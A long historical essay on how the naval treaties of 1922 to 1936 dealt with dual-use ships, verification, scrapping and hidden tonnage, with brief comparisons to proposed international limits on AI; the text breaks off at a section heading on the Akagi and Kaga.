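# Convertible ships and civil-military dual use in the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936, compared with AI

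## The naval treaties and five routes to a converted warship

Between 1922 and 1936 the leading naval powers signed three treaties that limited the size and guns of their warships and, until the end of 1936, the total tonnage each power could have in the main classes. Some warships, however, were converted from something else. A navy could finish a half-built battleship as an aircraft carrier, put a flight deck on a supply ship or passenger liner, turn a merchant shipyard over to building destroyers, or send civil aircraft to war. Some of these ships, shipyards and aircraft were dual use, meaning they had both military and civilian applications. Dual use is also one of the main objections to international limits on artificial intelligence, and writers on both sides of that argument cite the naval treaties as a precedent or a warning.

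### Types of ship

A battleship was a heavily armoured ship that carried the largest guns afloat and fought other battleships. A battlecruiser carried guns of the same size but gave up armour for speed. The treaties classed both as capital ships, which the powers defined in 1922 as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches in calibre. A cruiser was a smaller, usually fast warship used for scouting, patrol, and attacking or protecting trade. An aircraft carrier launched and landed aircraft on its deck. An auxiliary, such as an oiler, tender or depot ship, supported the fleet and was not designed to fight. Treaty tonnages are given in standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve feed water.

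### The Washington treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the three largest navies had plans that their governments could hardly pay for. Japan wanted an "eight-eight" fleet of sixteen large ships, all less than eight years old, and the United States wanted a navy "second to none". Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that the politicians had largely decided to stop the build-up before negotiations began. In 1919 the British government had told its services to budget as if no great war would come for ten years, and the American Congress was intent on balancing the budget. Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese navy minister who had drawn up the eight-eight plan, said he wanted to scrap it when he got the chance.

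Shipbuilding capacity affected the bargaining as much as existing ships did. Japan said it could accept no ratio below 10:10:7 with the United States and Britain, but the Americans insisted on 10:10:6. Katō accepted the lower ratio. Costlow quotes the advice he had received from naval officials in Tokyo, who warned that if the conference broke up, a building race would follow and Japan could not match the United States in numbers.

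The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922. It came into force on 17 August 1923, when the powers deposited their ratifications. The treaty text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States, committed the five to abandon their capital-ship programmes, keep only the ships on an agreed list, and scrap the rest under detailed rules. With a few stated exceptions, none of them could lay down a new capital ship until November 1931. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. The treaty also capped total tonnage in two classes.

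| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The capital-ship figures were ceilings on replacement tonnage, so they describe the fleets the powers would have once new ships had replaced old ones. At the start, Britain kept 22 capital ships totalling 580,450 tons, and the United States kept 18 totalling 500,650 tons. Japan's ceilings were 60 per cent of the American and British ceilings in both classes.

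The treaty limited every other warship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a power could build. Navies took advantage of this. Costlow, drawing on the naval historian Sadao Asada, describes how Japan took the lead in heavy cruisers during the 1920s and 1930s, intending them as substitutes for the battleships it could not have.

### The London treaty of 1930

The same five powers signed a second treaty in London on 22 April 1930, and it took effect on 31 December. The naval reference site NavWeaps reproduces the text as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The treaty extended the pause in capital-ship building to the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to dispose of nine more capital ships between them, though each could keep one of the nine, partly disarmed, for training. The treaty also closed a gap in the definition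 of a carrier, which in 1922 had covered only ships above 10,000 tons, by including a carrier "whatever its displacement".

The largest change was that the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan now accepted totals for the smaller classes too. These were the tonnages that they could not exceed on 31 December 1936:

| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
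| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty thus allowed Japan about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. France and Italy signed the treaty but did not agree to these limits. The UK Parliament's entry for the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (1930) lists no ratification by either country before 6 November 1936, eight weeks before almost all of the treaty expired. The *Procès-verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* (1936), on the legal site lagen.nu, is dated the same day and concerned the one part of the 1930 treaty that had no end date.

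### Japan's notice and the London treaty of 1936

Under Article XXIII, the Washington treaty could end no earlier than 31 December 1936, and any power that wanted it to end then had to give two years' notice. Japan's Privy Council took up the notice on 19 December 1934, the date of the *Resolution of Privy Council* (1934) in JACAR, the Japanese archive of historical records. The US government received the notice on 29 December, two days before the deadline. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, acknowledged it the same day and pointed out that the treaty stayed in force until the end of 1936. Hull's *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934) has the full statement.

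Hirosi Saito explained the decision in a separate note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. He wrote that Japan wanted to end the system of ratios and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly. None agreed, so Japan gave notice alone, which was enough to end the treaty for all five powers.

Later accounts often compress these dates. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American policy institute, describes Japan as withdrawing in 1934 and building without restriction while its former partners stayed bound. Japan was legally bound by the Washington treaty for two more years, after which the treaty bound nobody. The account is still partly right, because three of the former partners went on to sign new limits without Japan.

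They did so at a conference that opened in London on 9 December 1935, according to the State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*. On 25 March 1936 the United States, France, Britain and several members of the British Commonwealth signed a treaty that dropped national totals but kept limits on individual ships. According to NavWeaps's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the limits were 35,000 tons for a capital ship, 23,000 tons for a carrier and 2,000 tons for a submarine. Capital ships could carry 14-inch guns, or 16-inch guns if any of the 1922 signatories stayed out. Each party also promised to send the others the particulars of a new warship at least four months before laying its keel. If a country outside the treaty built beyond the limits, the parties could do the same after notice and consultation.

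The UK Parliament's entry for the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936) dates the last ratifications to 29 July 1937. The older treaties had lapsed seven months earlier, so none of the three treaties' limits on warships was in force during the first half of 1937. Italy joined the 1936 treaty in December 1938, but Japan never did.

### Five routes

All three treaties depended on distinguishing warships from other ships, and one class of warship from another. Navies had five ways to move a ship between these categories.

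Two of the five routes ran entirely within the navy. First, a power could finish the hull of a capital ship as an aircraft carrier. The negotiators of 1922 deliberately allowed this. Article IX let each power build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, 6,000 more than the normal limit, and use for them ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The treaty's stated reason was economy, and the carriers still counted against each power's total carrier allowance. Second, a power could build an auxiliary designed for later conversion. The 1922 treaty left fleet auxiliaries outside its 10,000-ton limit, and the treaties of 1930 and 1936 kept an exemption for them, with conditions on speed, guns and aircraft. A navy that had used up its carrier tonnage could therefore order a tender designed to take a flight deck later.

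The other three routes began in the civilian economy. In the most familiar, a navy requisitioned and armed a merchant ship. A fast liner with guns and a naval crew became an armed merchant cruiser, fit for patrol, blockade or raiding. A navy could also fit a flight deck to a large liner or cargo ship. Article XIV of the Washington treaty forbade most peacetime preparation for arming merchant ships, and the 1936 treaty repeated the rule almost word for word.

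Merchant shipyards were a less visible reserve. A yard that built freighters could switch to warships if it could get the guns, machinery and workers, and the treaties did not limit the number or size of a country's yards. They did bar yards in treaty countries from building warships above the limits, even for foreign customers, and under the 1922 treaty a power that went to war could not seize foreign warships being built in its yards for its own use. The nearest thing to a limit on industrial plant was Article XIX, under which the United States, Britain and Japan froze fortifications, bases and repair facilities in some of their Pacific territories. It did not restrict their home yards, even though Japan had accepted the lower ratio in 1922 more because of American yards than because of American ships.

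The remaining route was civil aviation. An air force could press transport aircraft into service, and a factory that made airliners could make bombers. The naval treaties limited the tonnage of aircraft carriers but not the number of aircraft a country could own, on land or at sea.

Only the merchant ship, the merchant yard and the civil aircraft are cases of civil-military dual use. A battlecruiser hull that becomes a carrier was naval property from the start, as was a submarine tender that acquires a flight deck. Such ships bear on the narrower question of whether a treaty that sorts naval vessels into classes can stop them from moving between classes. The distinction also affects who loses from a ban. A government that gives up a carrier conversion loses a carrier, but giving up fast liners also hurts its shipping companies and their passengers, and a rival that keeps building them has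 a legitimate commercial reason. Some ships are hard to classify as civil or naval, especially privately owned liners that a government helped to pay for because its navy might want them.

### The supposed lack of a civilian counterpart

One explanation for the success of limits on battleships is that battleships had no civilian counterpart. No shipping line had any use for 16-inch guns and side armour, so limiting such ships did not restrict commerce, and a government could not easily pass off a half-built one as a freighter. If this is why the naval treaties were possible, they offer little encouragement to anyone hoping to limit AI, because a company may sell the same model to a bank and to an army.

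The comparison now has practical importance. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on what the American side calls "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), in War on the Rocks, stresses that this is not arms control, because it neither restrains either side nor provides for verification. Others want actual limits on AI and have looked to the 1922 Washington treaty for a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would cap the amount of computation used to train an AI system, and its notes cite the Washington treaty's list of named ships to scrap. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the treaty because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody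 had yet built.

The opponents answer that AI has nothing comparable to count or separate. A commentary from the R Street Institute says, "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preprint on failures of coordination, goes further, arguing that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible" because the two are the same technology in different settings. It contrasts AI with nuclear and chemical weapons, for which it finds at least some separation between civilian and military forms.

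The explanation makes two claims about warships, that they had no civilian counterpart and that this made them easy to limit. The Washington treaty itself casts doubt on the first claim, because it includes an article about merchant ships that the negotiators had no reason to write unless they thought a liner could become a warship. The claim may hold for battleships but not for cruisers and carriers. Costlow's account of 1922 offers an alternative to the second claim, that Britain, Japan and the United States limited their fleets because they were short of money and had already lost the will to build. On that account, they might have reached much the same agreement over a weapon with many civilian counterparts, and the lack of a civilian battleship would have made the agreement easier to enforce but would not have caused it.

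## Why battleships could be counted without inspectors

Each of the five powers needed to know whether the others were keeping the 1922 treaty, but it provided no inspectors. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study of arms agreements between the world wars, found that none of the naval treaties set up a body to supervise compliance, and found no sign that the negotiators had considered one. The powers relied on one another's good faith and on what their own officers could find out. Capital ships required less trust than this suggests, because the negotiators had reduced compliance to a list of ships that a foreign officer could check.

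### Named ships and a common measure

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference by naming ships to be scrapped, and the finished treaty used the same method, listing by name and tonnage every capital ship each power could keep. The list has 70 names, including ten each for Japan, France and Italy. Britain and the United States could add two new ships each if they scrapped older ones in exchange. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, however old or weak, so nobody had to argue about the ships' fighting value.

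Limits on future ships required a common measure of weight, because navies had until then measured displacement in different ways. The negotiators chose standard displacement, which counted the crew, ammunition and stores but not the fuel. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, describes this as a compromise. American ships had to carry enough fuel to operate in the Pacific, while Italian ships could stay in the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted towards the limit, American designers would have had to give up guns or armour to carry it.

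The compromise made a rival's figures harder to check. As Naval Gazing points out, no ship was ever in this condition, with a full crew and full magazines but no fuel. Even an observer who managed to work out what a ship in harbour weighed would have had to estimate the fuel on board and subtract it.

The tonnages listed for the retained ships did not all follow the new definition either. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) let completed ships keep the tonnage their own navies had given them. It lists Japan's *Nagato* at 33,800 tons. An American recognition sheet, the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Nagato Class* (1942), gives 33,800 tons as the ship's "normal" displacement and 32,720 tons as its standard displacement. The discrepancy of about 3 per cent did little harm, because the treaty limited existing ships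 by naming the ones each navy could keep, and the tonnage only described them.

### Replacement by calendar

The treaty also fixed when the powers could build new ships. A power could replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion and lay the new keel after seventeen, which allowed three years for building. Tables set out the schedule of building and scrapping up to 1942. The United States, for example, was to lay down two ships in 1931, complete them in 1934 and scrap the *Florida*, *Utah* and *Wyoming* that year. By 1942 Britain and the United States would have fifteen capital ships each and Japan nine.

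The powers never followed this timetable, because they extended the building pause in 1930. The pause was easier to monitor than the timetable. Once the two permitted American ships were finished, any new capital-ship keel in an American or Japanese yard was a breach, unless it replaced a ship lost by accident. An observer did not need to know how large the new ship would be.

A power that built a replacement had to tell the others when it authorised the ship, laid its keel and completed it. It also had to report the standard displacement, the length and beam at the waterline, and the mean draught (the depth of hull below the water), but not the guns. Similar duties applied to warships built for countries outside the treaty, so a yard could not pass off an undeclared ship as a foreign order without creating another false record.

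The dimensions were useful because a floating ship displaces its own weight of water. Naval architects can estimate that weight by multiplying length, beam and draught in feet, multiplying the result by a coefficient for the fullness of the hull, and dividing by 35, the number of cubic feet in a ton of seawater. A hull 700 feet long and 100 feet wide, with a draught of 29 feet and a coefficient of 0.6, comes to 34,800 tons. Each additional foot of draught adds about 1,200 tons. A government that lied about the weight therefore had to lie about at least one dimension, and draught was the hardest to judge from a distance.

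The treaty limited changes to the ships each country kept. Countries could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship, but they could not alter the side armour or main guns, with a few exceptions for France, Italy and one British ship. Ten Japanese ships could gain 30,000 tons in total, almost the weight of another battleship, without breaking the treaty. Jon Hoffman, a Marine officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, notes that the United States modernised its old battleships so extensively that Britain protested.

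### How to scrap a battleship

The list of retained ships would have meant little if navies had kept the others in reserve. According to Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. Much of this tonnage was unfinished. Of the 28 ships on the American scrapping list, 13 have a listed age of zero because they were still under construction.

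The treaty required each power to ensure that a discarded ship "cannot be put to combatant use". The owner could sink the ship, break it up, or permanently convert it into a target, but could keep only one capital ship as a target at a time. Breaking up a ship meant removing or destroying all its machinery, boilers and armour, and all its deck, side and bottom plating.

The work had two deadlines. Within six months of the treaty coming into force, which meant by February 1924, the owner had to make the ship incapable of further warlike service. It had to land or destroy:

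- the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets, and the machinery that worked them
- the rangefinders and other fire-control instruments
- the ammunition, mines, torpedoes and torpedo tubes
- the wireless and all aircraft platforms
- either the conning tower and all the side armour, or all the main engines.

Within eighteen months, by February 1925, the owner had to finish the job by one of the three permitted methods.

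The first stage was reversible in principle, because a navy could store the guns ashore. But restoring the ship would have meant refitting the turrets and then either replacing the side armour or installing new engines, which was months of heavy dockyard work on a ship that foreign officers knew by name. After the second stage there was no ship to restore. A foreign observer could not easily confirm that the rangefinders had gone, but could see whether a battleship still had its turrets and, later, the sides of its hull.

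Two further rules barred a power from delaying the disposal of an old ship or reversing it. The owner had to start disarming the old ship by the day its replacement was complete, or within four years of laying the replacement's keel if construction ran late, so it could not keep the old ship armed by building the new one slowly. Article XIII prohibited turning a ship marked for scrapping back into a warship, except for the two hulls that each power could use for aircraft carriers. The ban held even in wartime, when a power could suspend most of its other obligations under the treaty.

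### What one hidden battleship would have been worth

If Japan and the United States had both been at their capital-ship ceilings, of 315,000 and 525,000 tons, and Japan had secretly built one more battleship of 35,000 tons, its fleet would have grown by 11.1 per cent, from 60 per cent of American tonnage to 66.7 per cent. In 1921 Japan had asked for 70 per cent, or 367,500 tons. The dispute over the ratio was therefore about 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships, and a single hidden ship would have given Japan two-thirds of the extra tonnage it had failed to win at the conference.

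Cheating on this scale was worthwhile but very hard to hide. The treaty's tables allowed three years from laying the keel to completion, and the largest ships took longer. Japan laid the keel of the battleship *Yamato* in a dry dock at Kure on 4 November 1937, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020), and HistoryNet dates its commissioning to 1941. Before starting, Japan had to modify several naval yards and install heavier lifting equipment, and foreign navies could notice these preparations.

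A rival was more likely to miss a hidden destroyer than a hidden battleship, because more yards could build a destroyer and it occupied a slip for less time, but missing one would have done little harm. A destroyer of 1,500 tons would have equalled 1.4 per cent of Japan's destroyer allowance under the 1930 treaty and 1 per cent of the American one. Japan would have had to hide eight of them to gain the same share of its allowance as one hidden battleship. Missing a battleship would have been serious, but it was unlikely because the ship was so large and took so long to build.

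### Watching without a right to inspect

The main observers were naval attachés, officers posted to embassies who reported on the host country's fleet. They and their headquarters were already counting ships before there was a treaty. Munson, a US Navy officer writing about the 1921 conference, describes how the Office of Naval Intelligence prepared figures on foreign warships, building programmes and spending for the American delegation. Around 1930 British codebreakers were also reading diplomatic telegrams from all four other signatories.

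In the 1920s, navies could get much of the information by asking for it. Pyke (2016), in *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, a thesis on American intelligence about Japan, found that the Japanese navy ministry fully answered the American attaché's written questions about its air service. When one reply confused the attaché in 1925, he asked for a meeting. A Japanese officer explained the figures and expressed interest in exchanging photographs of all the ships and aircraft then in service.

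Only nine American naval attachés served in Japan between the wars, and Pyke notes that they lacked the specialised training to spot subtle changes in technology. He rates American assessments of the Japanese navy as "consistently mediocre" and blames their errors mainly on Japanese secrecy, which became intense after the war in China began in 1937. Without firm evidence, American officers tended to assume that the Japanese would build and fight as they themselves did.

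Even so, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study reports that the admiralties' officers rarely complained of lacking the information to judge compliance. The one exception was the Pacific islands that Japan governed under a League of Nations mandate. Japan had promised not to fortify them, but it did not let naval observers tour them. American officers, who had at first scorned the idea of inspection, gradually came to want it. The Japanese records examined for the study did not support their suspicions, but those suspicions still helped persuade American officials that Japan would not honour a treaty. Japan could apparently have avoided some of this mistrust by letting a few visitors onto the islands.

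Historians have not found a battleship that any of the five powers built in secret while the Washington treaty was in force. Robert Farley, in 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race*, says the treaty benefited greatly from battleships being "easy to define and hard to hide". "Easy to define" needs a qualification, because observers could easily tell that a ship was a battleship but had much more trouble telling how heavy it was.

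### Understated weights

The 1968 study concluded that the signatories appeared to have honoured the naval treaties. It also found that the interwar agreements with the most elaborate inspection, above all the one imposed on Germany at Versailles, had the most violations. It explained the difference by whether a country had negotiated the terms or had them forced on it. That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison is also biased, because violations are less likely to be discovered where nobody has the right to inspect.

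Later accounts of Japan's cruisers suggest that the bias was real. Hoffman reports that Japan understated the displacement of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, when the treaty limit was 10,000. Naval Gazing describes the *Mogami* class as probably the worst violation of the tonnage limit. Farley writes that Japan built ships slightly larger than the treaty allowed and relied on secrecy and the lack of verification to get away with it.

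Hoffman argues that this cheating gained Japan little. It added no ships to the fleet, only room for more guns, armour or fuel in each one, and he credits Japan's early night victories in the Solomon Islands to tactics, training and weapons that did not depend on ship size. He may be right about the battles, but small overruns add up across a class. Four cruisers, each 3,000 tons over its declared weight, would have hidden 12,000 tons, or nearly 6 per cent of everything the 1930 treaty allowed Japan in cruisers. Any attaché would have noticed an extra 12,000-ton ship on a slip, but a study for the American government's arms control agency missed the overruns a generation later. Hoffman also counts the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as 3,000 tons over the limit.

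The German battleship *Bismarck* shows that a government might also prefer not to know about cheating. In a 1935 agreement with Britain, Germany accepted a limit of 35 per cent of British naval strength and promised to exchange information about its ships. In July 1936 it laid down the *Bismarck*, supposedly within the 35,000-ton limit. The head of British warship design inferred from the ship's reported broad beam and shallow draught that Germany meant to use it in the Baltic, against the Soviet Union. By early 1937 some officers in British naval intelligence suspected that the reported dimensions were false and that the ship was heavier and sat deeper in the water. They were right about the weight. According to Weapons and Warfare, officials were reluctant to listen because of the politics of appeasement and because of money, since proof of German cheating would have put pressure on Britain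 to build larger ships itself.

### The *Yamato*

The *Yamato* and its sister ship *Musashi*, the largest battleships ever built, did not violate the naval treaties, though writers often cite them as the great violation. Hoffman points out that Japan began the design in 1934, the year it gave notice, and laid the first keel in 1937, after the Washington and London limits had expired. He also describes them as 72,000-ton ships, twice the treaty size. HistoryNet gives 72,000 tons as the full-load displacement, which includes fuel, so the figure is not comparable with the treaty limit of 35,000 tons standard displacement. The ships were still far above the old limit.

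The Yamato-class battleships are a useful example because Japan went to great lengths to hide them. It screened the work from view and officially labelled the 18.1-inch guns as 40-centimetre weapons, or slightly under 16 inches. NavWeaps has collected the foreign estimates, mostly from John Prados's history of American naval intelligence in the Pacific.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Displacement (tons) | Main guns |
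|---|---|---|---|
| January 1938 | American attaché in Tokyo | well above 35,000 | 16-inch |
| Before the war | British, German and French attachés | 45,000 | probably twelve 16-inch |
| October 1942 | Office of Naval Intelligence | 35,000 | nine 16-inch |
| Spring 1943 | US Pacific Fleet intelligence | not given | nine 17.7-inch |
| February 1944 | American photo interpreters and ship designers | at least 60,000 | nine 18-inch |
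| August 1944 | Office of Naval Intelligence | 40,000 | doubtful that they exceeded 16-inch |

The first row is the most important for a treaty. In January 1938, despite tight Japanese secrecy, the American attaché, Captain Harold Bemis, reported that Japan was building two battleships well over 35,000 tons and planning a third. Japan had laid the *Yamato*'s keel less than three months earlier. Bemis's predecessor had warned in 1936 of designs for ships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons. If the limits had still applied, the United States would have known of a suspected breach almost four years before the ship entered service.

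The later rows are much less impressive. The estimate of October 1942 was lower than those of most pre-war attachés. In October 1943 American codebreakers read a message about "special type 40 cm" ammunition, and the false label strengthened the belief in 16-inch guns. Aerial photographs from February 1944 led the analysts to the right gun size, but the ship designers they consulted argued that such a ship would be impractical. In June 1944 a Japanese prisoner revealed that the label was false by repeating sailors' jokes about it. NavWeaps shows that American staff officers were using the correct figure to plan for battle by April 1945, so Weapons and Warfare goes too far in saying that the Americans did not learn the true size of the guns until after the war.

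The *Yamato* estimates bear directly on the London treaty of 1936, the last of the three naval treaties. The Washington treaty had combined limits on the size of each ship with a list and a building pause, both of which attachés could check by looking at shipyards. The London treaty relied on limits on displacement and guns, the two things foreign observers most often got wrong. To partly make up for this, the treaty added a confidential yearly exchange of building programmes to the advance notice of each new ship, but this could not help with Japan, which had stayed out of the treaty.

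## Capital-ship hulls finished as aircraft carriers

Under an exception to the 1922 scrapping rules, the United States and Japan finished four capital-ship hulls as aircraft carriers, the *Lexington*, *Saratoga*, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. All four were still front-line carriers in December 1941. Writers often credit the Washington treaty with promoting the carrier at the battleship's expense, and it probably brought forward the large American carriers, mainly because it freed two big hulls when Congress was reluctant to pay for new ships. But the treaty also capped carrier tonnage, and the two American conversions used almost half of the American allowance.

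### Article IX

The treaty normally limited a carrier to 27,000 tons, and the larger national totals were multiples of that figure. The United States and Britain were each allowed 135,000 tons, enough for five such ships, and Japan was allowed 81,000 tons, enough for three. Papers Past's *Cruiser Maximum*, an Auckland newspaper report from January 1922, describes the committee meeting that settled the totals. The Italian delegate complained that his country's proposed share would allow only one ship, when it needed two to keep one always in service. France wanted two carriers for European waters and one for its colonies. Lord Lee, the head of the British Admiralty, stressed that carriers were still experimental. A New Zealand delegate's report in the National Library of New Zealand notes that carriers were nevertheless the only class below the capital ship that the powers agreed to limit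 by ratio in 1922.

Article IX raised the limit to 33,000 tons for two carriers per power and, "in order to effect economy", let powers convert finished or unfinished hulls that would otherwise be scrapped. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, proposed the exception, which saved two of the ships that the American plan would have destroyed. According to Kansas State University, he had also advised Charles Evans Hughes on that plan, which was to stop building capital ships immediately. The navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, had wanted to keep building until the American and British battle fleets reached a million tons each.

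A carrier above 27,000 tons could have no more than eight guns if any of them exceeded 6 inches, not counting anti-aircraft guns and other small weapons, while a smaller carrier could have ten. The two ships allowed under the exception also counted towards a country's total carrier tonnage. At the full 33,000 tons each, they would take up 49 per cent of the American allowance and 81 per cent of the Japanese one. France and Italy could not have built two at full size, because 66,000 tons exceeded their allowances of 60,000 each.

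The replacement rules also made the choice hard to undo. The treaty treated carriers that existed or were under construction on 12 November 1921 as experimental, so navies could replace them at any time. The American hulls were still battlecruisers on that date, so the ordinary rule of twenty years' service applied to them. The United States could not have replaced them until 1947, if the treaty had lasted that long.

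### The price of a conversion

The United States had six Lexington-class battlecruisers under construction. Its designers were working on carriers before the conference ended. Shipscribe, a site on American ship design, lists five preliminary designs for a large, purpose-built carrier that predate the treaty limits. Officials had also compared the costs of a new ship and a conversion.

The estimated cost of a new carrier was $27.1 million, and that of converting a battlecruiser was $22.4 million, a saving of $4.7 million per ship, or about 17 per cent. The navy had already spent $6.7 million on each hull, so the full cost of a converted ship would be $29.1 million, $2 million more than a new one. The $22.4 million figure was the right one for the decision in 1922, because the navy could not recover the $6.7 million by scrapping the hull. Warship Projects' *Washington Cherry Trees I./ Part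 3* (2017) adds that the navy could save more by using material ordered for the *Ranger*, the least complete of the six battlecruisers.

The final cost of the two ships is less clear. A common figure is about $45 million, which would match the estimates almost exactly if it covered both ships but would be twice the estimate if it covered only one. The second reading would better explain why the navy found the conversions so expensive that it began looking for cheaper ways to take aircraft to sea.

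### From battlecruiser to carrier

The navy stopped work on the battlecruisers on 8 February 1922, two days after the treaty was signed. It chose to finish the *Lexington*, at Quincy in Massachusetts, and the *Saratoga*, at Camden in New Jersey, as carriers because they were the closest to completion. Neither hull was ready to launch. Builders had laid the *Saratoga*'s keel in September 1920 and the *Lexington*'s in January 1921.

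The General Board set out what it wanted from the conversion on 17 February, and the Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* reproduces a preliminary design dated the next day. A photograph taken on 8 March and held by NAVSEA, the navy's ship-engineering command, shows admirals with models of the battlecruiser and the proposed carrier, with three congressmen standing behind them. The navy reordered both ships as carriers on 1 July. It cancelled the other four on 17 August 1923, the day the treaty came into force, and they were broken up where they stood.

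The carrier kept the battlecruiser's hull, engines and underwater protection. The engines were turbo-electric, with steam turbines driving generators that powered motors on the propeller shafts. The navy had chosen this arrangement because American firms struggled to make geared turbines large enough for such ships. The table compares the battlecruiser design with the finished carrier.

| Feature | Battlecruiser design | Carrier as completed |
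|---|---|---|
| Main guns | eight 16-inch | eight 8-inch |
| Other guns | sixteen 6-inch and some anti-aircraft guns | twelve 5-inch anti-aircraft guns |
| Side armour | 5 to 7 inches | 5 to 7 inches |
| Engine power | 180,000 horsepower | 180,000 horsepower |
| Designed speed | 33 knots | 33.25 knots |
| Planned air group | none | 78 aircraft |

Above the hull the ship was almost entirely new. The builders added a teak flight deck 866 feet long and, under it, a hangar 424 feet long and about 70 feet wide, with two aircraft lifts. They stored aviation fuel in compartments of the torpedo protection system. The ship carried as many 8-inch guns as Article IX allowed, in four turrets along the starboard side. The navy's design bureau wanted guns because it doubted that aircraft alone were enough armament for a warship. The guns could in theory fire to port across the flight deck, but the blast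 would probably have damaged the deck.

Compared with a carrier designed from the start, a converted battlecruiser would be half a knot slower, with 16 per cent less hangar space and a narrower deck at the stern, where aircraft landed. But it would have better torpedo protection and more room for bombs. Other faults appeared in service. *Carrier Evolution IV* (MacDonald, 1962), part of a series in the navy's aviation magazine, quotes a document in which officers reported that, at about 22 knots or more, the ship shook too much for precise work, such as cutting a screw thread, in the aircraft workshops near the stern.

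The *Saratoga* entered service on 16 November 1927 and the *Lexington* on 14 December. Both exceeded their designed speed, reaching 34.5 knots in trials. They remained the largest American carriers until 1945.

The conversions had saved money but not time. The *Saratoga* took almost five years and five months from the new order in July 1922 to commissioning. The next American carrier, a much smaller ship built from scratch, took three years and seven months from contract to commissioning. A navy hoping to overtake its rivals before they could respond would have gained little from a half-built battlecruiser, at least at the pace and budgets of peacetime.

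### Were the American ships too heavy?

The designers expected each ship to displace nearly 36,000 tons, 3,000 tons over even the higher limit. They could have saved weight by installing half the engine power, but the navy refused because that would have made the ships about 7 knots slower.

The United States relied on the treaty clause that let powers add 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to existing ships. American officials argued that they could add this weight during construction, which raised the limit from 33,000 to 36,000 tons.

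The wording gives this argument little support. The clause covers the reconstruction of "retained capital ships or aircraft carriers", but the *Lexington* was not on the list of capital ships that the United States could keep, and it was not yet a carrier. The negotiators apparently had a mid-life refit in mind. The clause also covers only external bulges and deck armour, whereas the *Lexington*'s designers could have solved their weight problem by fitting smaller engines, which suggests that the excess came from the ship as a whole and not just from added protection. The best case for the American reading is that Article IX treats the hulls as existing ships, and that their underwater protection served the purpose the clause describes.

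The other powers never challenged the American interpretation. The navy counted each ship as 33,000 tons, which left a combined 6,000 tons out of the national total. Hoffman's view that both ships broke the limit seems more natural, although the Americans could cite a published clause, unlike the Japanese officials who understated the weight of their cruisers.

### The remaining 69,000 tons

Two ships at 33,000 tons each left the United States 69,000 tons for all its other carriers. In 1927 the General Board recommended building a 13,800-ton carrier in each of the next five years, which would have used exactly that amount.

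Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the navy's aviation bureau, gave a reason besides the treaty for choosing a small ship. He argued that small carriers could operate more aircraft than the same tonnage of large ones. The first of the new ships, the *Ranger*, gave his argument some support. It could operate 75 aircraft on 14,500 tons, or about 5.2 per thousand tons, while the *Lexington*'s planned group of 78 came to about 2.4 per thousand tons, even at its official weight.

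The board had settled on the size before the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* entered service, so it could not draw on experience with either. It changed its mind before the *Ranger* was launched, deciding that an effective carrier needed at least 20,000 tons. The navy then had to fit larger ships into what remained of the allowance. The table uses MacDonald's figures and counts the *Enterprise* at the same weight as its sister, the *Yorktown*.

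| Carrier | Entered service | Tons | Allowance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | 1927 | 66,000 | 69,000 |
| *Ranger* | 1934 | 14,500 | 54,500 |
| *Yorktown* | 1937 | 19,800 | 34,700 |
| *Enterprise* | 1938 | 19,800 | 14,900 |
| *Wasp* | 1940 | 14,700 | 200 |

The *Wasp* was smaller than the two carriers before it because the navy had only 14,900 tons left under the treaty limit when it ordered the ship. The limit expired before the *Wasp* entered service, but the ship's size was already set by then. If the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* had been counted at their true weight, only 8,900 tons would have remained, and the *Wasp* as built would have broken the limit.

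### The *Akagi* and the *Kaga*

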